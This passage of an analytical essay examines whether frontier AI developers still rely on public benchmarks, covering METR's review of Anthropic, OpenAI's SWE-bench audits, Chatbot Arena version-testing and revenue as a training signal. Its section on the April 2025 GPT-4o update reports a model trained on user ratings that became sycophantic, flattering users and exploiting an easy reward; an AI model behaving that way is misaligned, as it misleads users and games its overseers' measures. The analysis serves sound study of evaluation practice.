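OpenAI calls its efforts to measure this "still preliminary". It says measures tied directly to research progress, such as how often agents succeed, are complex to develop and validate. So the company has tests of AI research, as the first premise requires, but is less sure how good they are.

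Some of these measurements also rest on public work. The AL0–AL5 scale comes from Epoch AI, as does the list of research activities that OpenAI uses to sort what its agents do. A developer can use a public design with its private data to build an internal evaluation that might have taken it much longer to devise alone.

### An outside check on Anthropic

Until recently, almost everything known about internal evaluations came from the developers themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a partial exception. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and had access to data on training and computing power, results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their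 models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate draws on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. AECI scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released.

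The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had benchmark results for these models, which nobody outside the company could test. This is good evidence that Anthropic knows things about its models that outsiders can't learn from public scores. But METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might overstate the real improvement. Many public benchmarks have the same limitation, so Anthropic's private view of its models may be more complete than the public's but not much less biased.

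Measurements that rely on staff opinion look weaker. Anthropic employees estimated in informal Slack polls that the company's latest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February report on the risks of its models. METR thought that the survey's size, questions and framing made it poor evidence, and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. A large developer can therefore use an internal measurement in an important safety assessment even if outside experts consider it weak evidence.

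METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Because public reports can understate progress as well as exaggerate it, outsiders can't treat what a developer publishes as a fair sample of what it knows.

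They also cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said the redactions protected information "that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Anthropic evidently believes that published information can speed up its rivals, but McCandlish was talking about the causes of its progress, and a competitor could learn much more from these than from a list of test questions. He also said that the information was commercially sensitive, so safety was not the only reason to withhold it.

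### Tests that are also training tasks

Anthropic's training-code task could also serve as an RL environment, because it already has an automatic grader. A developer can use one stock of such tasks for both testing and training. For example, a developer with 1,000 automatically graded programming problems could train a model on 900 and keep the other 100 as an internal evaluation. For the next model, it could swap problems between the two groups, or train on all 1,000 and buy new ones for testing.

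The 100 problems are a fair test of whether the model can solve more problems of the same sort, but a less reliable test of programming in general, because the model was trained on 900 problems by the same makers, with the same kind of grader. A public benchmark by someone else might reveal a weakness that both sets of problems share. This is a reason to doubt the second premise even for a developer with very many private tests.

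Much of this stock comes from outside suppliers. Citing an earlier news report, Maxwell Zeff wrote in TechCrunch in September 2025 that leaders at Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. He described suppliers including Surge and Mercor, which had grown by selling human-made training data, and a young company called Mechanize. The figure was under discussion a year ago and isn't a confirmed budget, and it doesn't separate training environments from testing ones. But even a fraction of it would pay for many internal evaluations, including expensive ones that need unpublished software flaws.

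A market like this makes the redundancy argument more plausible in one way. A developer can order a test without having the idea or the staff to build it, so it may wait only weeks. If a supplier sells similar environments to several developers, they all get the same target without a public benchmark. But someone still has to choose the tasks. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has suggested that developers draw inspiration from benchmarks when they create their environments, and where they do, the private test exists partly because of the public one.

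Good graders may become more valuable as AI agents take over running experiments. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

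The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells, so a high score didn't bring an equally large practical gain. Still, a developer could have agents like these search for ways to raise its score on any automatically graded benchmark, public or private. That work used to take researchers' time, and developers had little to spare for other people's tests. If it now costs a few thousand dollars, a large developer might work towards a public benchmark that it would once have ignored.

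### OpenAI's two SWE-bench decisions

OpenAI's treatment of two programming benchmarks shows how a large developer's public and private tests interact. SWE-bench, published in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software, given the bug report and the code. The model passes if its fix satisfies tests that the original code failed and doesn't break anything else. Some of the problems were unfair or unclear, so OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 of them and kept 500. It published these in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified, which other developers widely adopted.

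OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were at fault. It audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. Often the tests rejected correct solutions, for instance by requiring a function name that the problem never mentioned.

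That percentage of the 138 difficult problems comes to 82, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems. If the other problems were sound, and a model could solve none of the 82 without having seen the answers, the most it could score without seeing them would be about 84%. The best models were already scoring close to that.

OpenAI also found contamination. It had GPT-5 question a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the problems over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem's wording for some tasks. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It recommended that developers report results on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks.

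It withdrew this recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI had AI agents and human engineers examine 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged as suspicious. The agents' review, which a researcher checked, found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken. If that is right, the best model must have passed at least roughly a third of the broken tasks. Some of these had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass.

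OpenAI hasn't fully explained what it uses instead. In February it said that it was building new coding evaluations, and it cited GDPval, its test of professional work, as an example to follow. Experts write GDPval's tasks specially for the test, and trained reviewers grade the answers. In July OpenAI named no replacement for SWE-bench Pro, but said that it reports "a variety of external and internal benchmarks" with each release and hoped that others would get experienced programmers to build new benchmarks.

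OpenAI gave up the standard programming benchmark and then its successor, but kept developing programming models. This gives some support to the view that public benchmarks are redundant for large developers. A company that can have engineers review hundreds of problems can also pay them to write new ones. OpenAI may have used the public scores mainly to show outsiders how its models compared, while its researchers relied on better tests that it never described.

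But OpenAI took 18 months to give up a programming benchmark it had made itself, and then recommended another without discovering that nearly a third of the tasks were broken. That would be odd if it had equally good internal tests all along. OpenAI also wrote that flaws in evaluations can end up "affecting research priorities", which comes close to admitting that tests redirect effort, although the statement covers internal tests as well as public ones. The company has also asked industry and academia for new benchmarks, which it wouldn't need to do if its own were good enough for every purpose, including comparison with its competitors.

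In June, four months after OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, calling it unsuitable for measuring the best models, Anthropic was still citing SWE-bench results as evidence of rapid progress. It noted that faulty questions often keep benchmark scores below 100%. Anthropic was writing for the public, so the citation doesn't show that its researchers still used SWE-bench to choose between models.

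Internal tests also become less informative as models improve. One forum commenter pointed to an Anthropic system card, a developer's published document on a new model's abilities and risks, in which the company said that all its evaluations of AI research were close to saturation. A developer in this position still has a test, but can no longer learn much from it about its best models. In the simple model from the previous section, the chance that OpenAI or Anthropic has no programming test must be close to zero. They are much more likely to have a test that is somewhat worse than the best public one, and in that model this can delay a large developer more than the small risk of having no test.

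## How far do users and revenue decide what gets built?

The redundancy argument also depends on developers wanting an ability whether or not anyone publishes a benchmark of it. Large developers have reason to want some abilities anyway, because customers pay for them. Customers can influence a model directly, if the company trains it on their ratings, or indirectly, if managers put staff and computing power into whatever sells. The best-documented case of direct influence is an update to ChatGPT that went wrong in April 2025.

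### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the episode in unusual detail. The update changed GPT-4o, which had been in ChatGPT for about a year and which OpenAI had already updated several times to improve its personality and helpfulness. For such updates, the company often tests many small training changes separately, combines them into one model and evaluates that model for launch.

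Part of this training is reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals. These measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The model's final behaviour depends on how much weight OpenAI gives each signal.

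For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings had probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

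In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) suspected that the new reward was too easy to exploit. He wrote that reinforcement learning with several rewards always optimises the simplest one. "Always" is too strong, but a minor signal can dominate. Suppose the main reward makes up 80% of the total score and user approval 20%, and that the same amount of training can raise either the main reward by one point or approval by ten. Better answers would then add 0.8 points to the total and flattery would add 2, so training would favour flattery even though approval has only a quarter of the main reward's weight.

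OpenAI had four kinds of check before launch, and none of them stopped the update:

| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions) | Mathematics, programming, conversation, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert trials, or "vibe checks" | How the model feels to staff who know the Model Spec well | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
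| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not cover sycophancy |
| A/B tests | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against the unease of a few testers. It launched the update because the users who had tried it responded well, a decision it later called wrong. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

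OpenAI trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the same kind of data was one of the measures in its A/B tests. If people tend to reward flattery, a model trained on their approval will do well when the company tests it for approval. The A/B tests were therefore a poor check for sycophancy, however many people took part. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no launch test for it, so the company put the goals it could measure ahead of this written one. Lambert thinks researchers generally trust a number over a gut feeling.

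The episode shows that user signals can change how a large developer trains a model and can outweigh the judgement of its own experts. These signals can also conflict. People in the A/B test liked the model, but the wider public objected within days. In its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a fault that only a small share of them noticed would still have produced many complaints.

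But the episode offers little evidence about how OpenAI chooses which new abilities to pursue. The model could already hold a conversation, and the ratings changed its manner. OpenAI doesn't explain why it was working on memory or fresher data, and its account doesn't suggest that a thumbs-down led anyone to start a new line of research. Users rate answers that the model has already given. Someone who assumes that ChatGPT can't run a laboratory experiment won't ask it to, so they won't leave a rating that reveals the gap.

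Lambert also doubts that commercial pressure reaches the relevant staff directly. Some well-respected people he knew thought OpenAI had made GPT-4o flattering on purpose. He disagreed, and reported that leading people who train models' behaviour at several companies weren't thinking about user retention at all. They were working on other problems, such as getting models to answer sensitive questions that they wrongly refuse. His account is second-hand, and a company can pursue retention without telling the people who adjust a model's behaviour. If he is right, though, users influenced GPT-4o through a technical choice about rewards, rather than through a plan to keep them in the app longer.

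### Demand for programming

If customers decide which abilities developers pursue, programming should be the clearest case. Anthropic's accounts became public in October 2026, as it prepared to sell shares on the stock market. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. It reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

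Anthropic has occasionally disclosed Claude Code's revenue. Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) reports that in February Claude Code had a run-rate revenue (current sales projected over a year) of more than $2.5 billion, about 18% of the company's $14 billion. Programming as a whole must account for a larger share, because other companies pay Anthropic to use its models in their own programming tools. One of them was Cursor, a direct competitor of Claude Code. The Decoder's *Anthropic could soon be valued at $170 billion* (2025) reports that Cursor's own annualised revenue rose tenfold to $500 million between November 2024 and June 2025. The following month, Anthropic put Claude Code's at more than $200 million.

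An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called Claude Code the biggest catalyst of Anthropic's growth. Demand for office work looks much weaker per person. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that business users who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average. A developer deciding where to assign researchers would notice this difference in demand.

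However, Daily Sabah credits Anthropic's early focus on training models for programming with attracting business customers, so the focus came before most of the revenue. Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025, after a year in which the whole company earned less than it now earns in a week. Anthropic may well have expected programming to sell, but its managers could have formed that expectation partly from public evidence of what models were becoming good at.

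Customers may also be unable to ask for a kind of product they have never seen. The filing claims that Claude Code changed the market's understanding of what an AI system could do. Anthropic has an interest in making this claim, but it is plausible, since few businesses in 2023 would have asked for an agent that works through a large codebase on its own.

Anthropic wants Claude to be good at programming partly for its own use. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* quotes the company's filing as saying that "each version of Claude is used to help build the next". Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and the company also uses it to run experiments, produce training data and automate evaluations. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets this loop as the core of the business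 plan and says that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

This motive strongly supports the third premise for the abilities that worry people most. Even if customers stopped paying for programming, Anthropic would still want a model that could speed up its own research. But the filing is written for investors and describes the company in 2026, so it isn't good evidence of why Anthropic turned to programming years earlier.

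In the simple model of time saved, a developer with a strong commercial motive would make appreciable progress without the public benchmark, because it would be working on the ability anyway and would probably soon build its own test. A benchmark might still speed up the work, since knowing that customers want a model that programs well doesn't help a developer choose between two training methods.

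### Do scores bring in customers?

Revenue and benchmarks are hard to separate in practice as influences on what developers build. A high public score in programming can attract customers, and the company then spends more on programming because it sells. Its managers would truthfully say that they were responding to revenue, but the benchmark would have helped to bring in that revenue.

An investor note from PitchBook (2026) shows how outsiders use benchmark scores. PitchBook gave Anthropic 9.0 for the durability of its "moat", or protection against competitors. It first cited Claude Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro, 69.2% to 58.6%, and called this the benchmark most correlated with real programming performance. OpenAI found that about 30% of the tasks in that benchmark were broken. PitchBook then said that the moat was really Claude Code and its place in customers' working routines.

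In the note, an analyst treats a public score as commercially important, but less so than the product. The note doesn't show that any customer bought Claude because of SWE-bench Pro. A company that wants a programming agent can try two of them on its own code for a week, and it will learn more from that than from a leaderboard. The score may matter more when the company is deciding which two to try.

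A model can also score well on a benchmark while its developer's growth slows. According to thezvi, people disliked Opus 4.8 and the models just before and after it, and Anthropic did worse than its rivals for a time. Anthropic's growth then slowed in the third quarter of 2026. If thezvi is right, many users disliked the model that led SWE-bench Pro in PitchBook's comparison. This fits the view that customers judge models by experience. But the evidence is one blogger's impression of users' opinions, and OpenAI had released stronger models than GPT-5.5 in the meantime.

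Measuring how much of the demand depends on public scores would require something like a programming model that was clearly better in use but had no published results, or a record of which evidence buyers looked at before they signed. Revenue from programming is good evidence that Anthropic wants the ability now, but without either of those, it is weaker evidence that Anthropic would have wanted it as early or as much if nobody had published a programming benchmark.

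### Revenue and ratings as guides to training

A developer guided by revenue alone could learn little about what to build, as the slowdown at Anthropic shows. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* puts the company's revenue at $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third. Quarterly growth therefore fell from about 147% to 45%. The article calls the reason for this slowdown the biggest open question about the company's finances, and suggests that demand for Claude Code and other products may be nearing saturation.

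Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* offers different explanations: competition from OpenAI's programming agent Codex, large customers moving staff to tools they built themselves, and companies limiting what their engineers may spend on AI. Besides the quality of the models, thezvi mentions unpopular data retention terms and a possible seasonal dip. A better model would help with some of these problems, but others need lower prices, different contract terms or patience. None of the explanations identifies an ability that Claude lacks. Managers who knew only the revenue could not tell whether researchers or the sales department should handle the problem.

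Revenue also reflects some customers much more than others. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that the five largest customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Another 5% to 7% came from customers who broke the company's policies or terms of service. Some outside experts believe that much of this was distillation, which means querying a model an enormous number of times to train another model on its answers. Part of the apparent demand may therefore come from competitors copying Claude.

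Other signals have other weaknesses. The entries below are rough judgements, partly from OpenAI's account and partly from how each method works.

| Signal | When a developer gets it | What the developer learns | Main cost | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically graded test | Within hours, at most stages of training | Which particular tasks the model fails | Building the test | Contamination, or training too narrowly towards the test |
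| Expert trial | Within days, once the model can hold a conversation | Faults that nobody thought to measure | Time of skilled staff | Depends on the testers' taste |
| Thumbs up or down | Minutes after an answer, once people use the model | Whether one answer pleased one person | Almost nothing | Rewards flattery |
| A/B test | Within days or weeks, shortly before launch | Which of two versions people prefer | Many users, who bear the risk of a bad model | Rewards flattery and misses slow effects |
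| Revenue | Weeks or months after launch | Which products people pay for | Almost nothing extra | Also depends on prices, rivals and a few large customers |

Revenue follows use fairly closely at Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that the company earned about $3.8 billion in 2025 from customers who pay by usage and $789 million from subscribers. If businesses use Claude less, most of the effect appears on their next bills. But by then the company has finished the model, having made many of the decisions behind it months earlier.

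An A/B test comes earlier and is more precise, but only for a developer with many users. Suppose people see answers from two versions side by side, and the better version would win 51% of the time in the long run. A company that wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, needs about 20,000 independent comparisons. ChatGPT's users could supply these quickly, but a company with 2,000 customers would struggle to collect them. Even OpenAI can't use this method to choose between two data mixtures by training a small model on each, because neither model would be good enough to give to the public. It runs A/B tests only on models that it already thinks may be an improvement and that have been through its safety checks.

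Ratings are especially easy to game unintentionally, as are public leaderboards built from users' votes. Revenue is harder to win by flattery, since a business will eventually notice if its agreeable programming agent writes bad code. But revenue can reward inefficiency, because customers pay for each token, a small unit of text, and a model that needs twice as many tokens for the same job brings in more money until they notice. Customers do seem to notice, since companies have begun to limit their spending and Anthropic advertises in its filing that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. In this case customers seem to favour a cheaper model, which isn't necessarily a more capable one.

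Developers combine the signals, and tests are usually the ones researchers can use day to day. OpenAI describes its offline evaluations as a proxy for how useful a model is to its users. Lambert takes these to include both public evaluations, such as the science questions of GPQA, and similar private ones, although OpenAI doesn't name any in its account. Developers can use a test in place of users hundreds of times during development, at stages when no user could try the model.

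Developers turn customer complaints into tests because they can't train a model on a complaint alone. If customers say that a programming agent gives up too early, its engineers need tasks on which it gave up and a way to check whether the next version completes each one. If a good public benchmark of long programming tasks already exists, they may use it instead of writing their own. A public benchmark can therefore help a developer sooner achieve an ability that it wants entirely because of its customers.

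OpenAI similarly began adding a launch test for sycophancy within days of a public backlash. Researchers had studied the problem well before April 2025, and the company had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time, but neither the published research nor those discussions had led to a test. The complaints gave the company a reason to build one, but its staff still had to decide what counts as sycophancy and how to score it.

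## Do the largest developers still train toward public benchmarks?

A developer with excellent internal tests and plenty of customers can still train with public benchmarks in mind. It might put a benchmark's questions into the training data, which is cheating. It might train on similar tasks, which nobody forbids and which may also improve the model in other ways. Or it might build several versions of a model and release the one that scores highest. No large developer has published a full account of what goes into its training, so the evidence has to be pieced together from experiments, statistics, an audit of one leaderboard and the testimony of insiders.

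### Practising for the test

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt called practice on similar tasks "training on the test task", which they defined as any training that draws on knowledge of how people will later test the model. They didn't consider it malpractice, and it is much like a student working through past exam papers. But they argued that it makes comparisons unfair, because one model may have had more of this training than another.

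Researchers compared older and newer models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems. Among models trained with equal computing power, the newer ones scored higher. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on questions of the relevant type and retested them. The older models quickly caught up, so most of the newer models' advantage had apparently come from training on similar questions rather than from better training methods.

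This is good evidence that developers were preparing models for public benchmarks, and that the preparation mostly raised scores. But the researchers needed models they could download and train further, so we can infer little from the result about the best models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were selling at the time. Reinforcement learning has also made practice a much larger part of training since then, and the gains go well beyond better test-taking. For instance, a little extra practice is very unlikely to let a model from 2023 match Claude Mythos Preview on Anthropic's training-code task.

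In November 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who now runs a company called SSI, in an episode titled *Ilya Sutskever*. Sutskever tried to explain why models did so well on difficult tests while their economic impact lagged far behind. He said that when developers trained mainly on text, they used all the text they could get, so they didn't have to choose. With reinforcement learning, they have to choose what to train on because someone has to make each environment. He had heard that every company has teams that do nothing but produce new environments, and he thought these teams "take inspiration from the evals", probably without meaning to. In his account, they want the model's results to look great at launch, so they ask what training would help with the tests it will face.

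Sutskever's account is an informed guess. He knows the industry well, but he was partly repeating what others had told him, and he named no company or benchmark. He also offered it as one of two possible explanations for a puzzle, the other being that reinforcement learning makes models too narrowly focused. If he is right, counting a large developer's private tests and environments will exaggerate its independence from public benchmarks.

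Benchmarks that influence training don't necessarily speed up AI. Sutskever argued that models trained this way are worse in use than their scores suggest. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while a more gifted student practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. He and Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career. If developers are building models like the first student, public benchmarks have redirected their effort towards something of limited use and may have delayed more useful work. Patel raised the possibility of training on a wider range of tasks, including the judgement needed to build a good application. A developer that did this would lose less by taking ideas from tests.

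Sutskever was also describing the models of 2025. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about seven times that of all of 2025, so the gap he wanted to explain between scores and economic impact has probably narrowed.

### Choosing between versions on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of large developers using a public benchmark before launch is Chatbot Arena, a website that has ranked models by popular vote since 2023. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a model *i* of strength *π*ᵢ beats a model *j* of strength *π*ⱼ with probability *π*ᵢ/(*π*ᵢ + *π*ⱼ). On the Arena's scale, a model that leads another by 100 points is expected to win about 64% of the votes between them.

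Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, audited the Arena using records of about two million of these contests. They found that developers could enter several unreleased versions of a model under false names and see how each one did. Among versions entered between January and March 2025, they counted 27 from Meta, all in the month before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. The audit found none from academic groups.

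First place on the leaderboard also changed suspiciously fast. A Google model took it on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model on 20 November, and a different Google model the next day. Developing a new model takes longer than a day, so Google had probably been testing several versions at once.

Singh and colleagues mainly objected that this inflates scores. If a developer enters 27 identical copies of a model, some will score higher than others by luck, and publishing only the highest score will overstate the model's strength. To demonstrate this, they entered two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052. Four other models ranked between them.

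The size of the gain from luck is disputed. The summary of their simulation gives about 100 points for 10 versions, but the main text gives about 50 points for 20 versions, so it is hard to trust either figure. LMArena, which runs the Arena, estimated about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. A model with an 11-point lead wins only about 52% of the votes. LMArena added that the effect fades to zero as new visitors vote on the released model, and that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margin of error.

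Both parties have an interest in the dispute. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and they disclosed this. LMArena, which was defending its own product, denied favouring anyone and said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. By its count, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

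*Feedback on Figure 7*, a short technical note that defends the Arena against the simulation, distinguishes a version that got a lucky score from one that voters actually prefer. This distinction matters more for acceleration than the dispute about luck. If the 27 Meta versions differed, the highest-scoring one was probably better than the others at pleasing Arena visitors. The note argues that helping a developer find that version is part of a benchmark's job, and LMArena made the same argument in its reply.

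The critics and the Arena agree that large developers used a public benchmark to choose between versions of an unreleased model. This goes further than announcing a finished model's score. The audit doesn't show whether Meta also used the votes on one batch of versions to decide how to train the next, which would be hill-climbing.

In its first response, the Arena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, thought this missed the point, because a company that can test dozens of versions and publish only the best score has an incentive to game the leaderboard. The other scores would also have helped outsiders judge how reliably the company makes good models.

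A developer's internal tests may not settle such a choice. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a Cohere model, both candidates for release that had done well on the company's own measures. One scored 1,097 and the other 1,059, with nine models between them. The margins of error overlap slightly, so the difference may be partly luck. If it is real, Cohere learned something from the votes that it had not learned from its internal evaluations.

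Llama 4 shows how little training toward a benchmark can do for users. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, one of the new models, Maverick, rose to second place on the Arena in April 2025, but people who tried it didn't find it that good. Meta appeared to have entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one it gave the public. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when Llama 4 was released, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the company had fudged the results a little by using different models for different benchmarks. LeCun didn't run the Llama team and had left Meta by then to start his own company, but his statement fits what users had noticed.

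Meta spent effort on a public ranking and got a score that didn't reflect its released model. That effort went into a version most people never used, so it can hardly have sped up anything they did use. The 27 trials are more ambiguous, because some of what Meta learned from the votes may have gone into the released models. Even then, Meta could have learned much the same thing without the Arena, though less discreetly, by running A/B tests on its own apps, which have billions of users.

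### Do the advertised benchmarks stand out?

If large developers trained narrowly for the benchmarks they advertise, their models should look stronger on those than on others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found a difference of only 0.12 units, or about two months of progress. The strength of this evidence depends on how the analysis sorted the benchmarks and how small a difference it could detect.

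The researchers classed a benchmark as "optimized-for" if they found reported results for it in the blog posts, papers or videos of eight developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral). Unreported benchmarks tend to be newer and harder, so they kept only benchmarks created since 2024 to make the two groups comparable. They then compared the nine remaining reported benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, with ten unreported ones.

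They used a permutation test to check whether a gap of 0.12 units was larger than chance would produce. They ignored the labels, divided the benchmarks at random into two equal groups and measured the gap between them. They did this 100 times for each of the 20 benchmarks that served as the anchor linking the groups. The share of random gaps at least as large as the real one (the p-value) ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05, so the difference was not statistically significant.

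With so few benchmarks, the test was fairly weak, so this result doesn't rule out an effect. If the random gaps roughly follow a bell curve, a p-value of 0.22 at 0.12 units implies that the observed gap would have had to reach about 0.2 to 0.25 units, or three to four months of progress, to count as significant. Developers could have inflated their advertised scores by two months, the size of the estimated gap, and this test would usually have missed it.

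The labels are also crude. A benchmark that only Mistral had reported would count as "optimized-for" when the researchers assessed Claude. Such mislabelling shrinks the measured gap. Suppose that narrow training puts a model six months ahead on a benchmark, but developers train this way for only three of the nine benchmarks they report. The average advantage over all nine would then be two months, which is what the study found. The dataset also leaves out systems heavily tuned for one benchmark, such as specialized agent software for SWE-bench Verified. That makes sense for measuring general capability, but it removes the most obvious cases of tuning.

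Google DeepMind, whose models are in the data, paid for the work and employs two of the five authors. The code is public, so anyone who suspects bias can rerun the analysis with different labels.

Sutskever could still be right that training aimed at tests explains why models disappoint in use, even though the small gap seems to contradict him. Most of the unreported benchmarks, like the reported ones, consist of self-contained tasks with clear instructions and a score at the end, so training for one group should help with the other. It may help much less with a colleague's vague request about an undocumented codebase. The study compares one group of benchmarks with another, so it can't detect a gap between benchmarks in general and ordinary work.

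The same analysis also suggests that developers have different priorities. The researchers predicted each model's score on a benchmark from its general capability and looked for large errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google more for tasks with images.

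SWE-bench Verified may not explain Anthropic's strength in programming. Google's models stood out on GeoBench even though none of the eight developers had reported a score on it, so a company can specialise in something without advertising a benchmark for it. Anthropic also had strong reasons to specialise even without the benchmark, because it earns a great deal from programming and uses Claude for its own research.

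### What hiding the questions changes

Keeping a benchmark's questions secret prevents contamination, but developers can still train models on similar questions. Students prepare for the SAT in the same way, without having seen the questions, because they know what kind to expect.

A developer can also train toward a benchmark whose questions are secret. Suppose the makers of a benchmark announce 300 secret research-level mathematics problems, each with a numerical answer that a program can check, and publish five examples. A large developer could pay mathematicians to write 3,000 problems in the same style and use them as an RL environment. Its score would rise even if no questions leaked. The model might be better at mathematics, or it might have learned mainly to handle problems that end in a checkable number. Keeping the questions secret doesn't help distinguish between these possibilities,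 and it leaves developers with most of what they need to train toward the benchmark.

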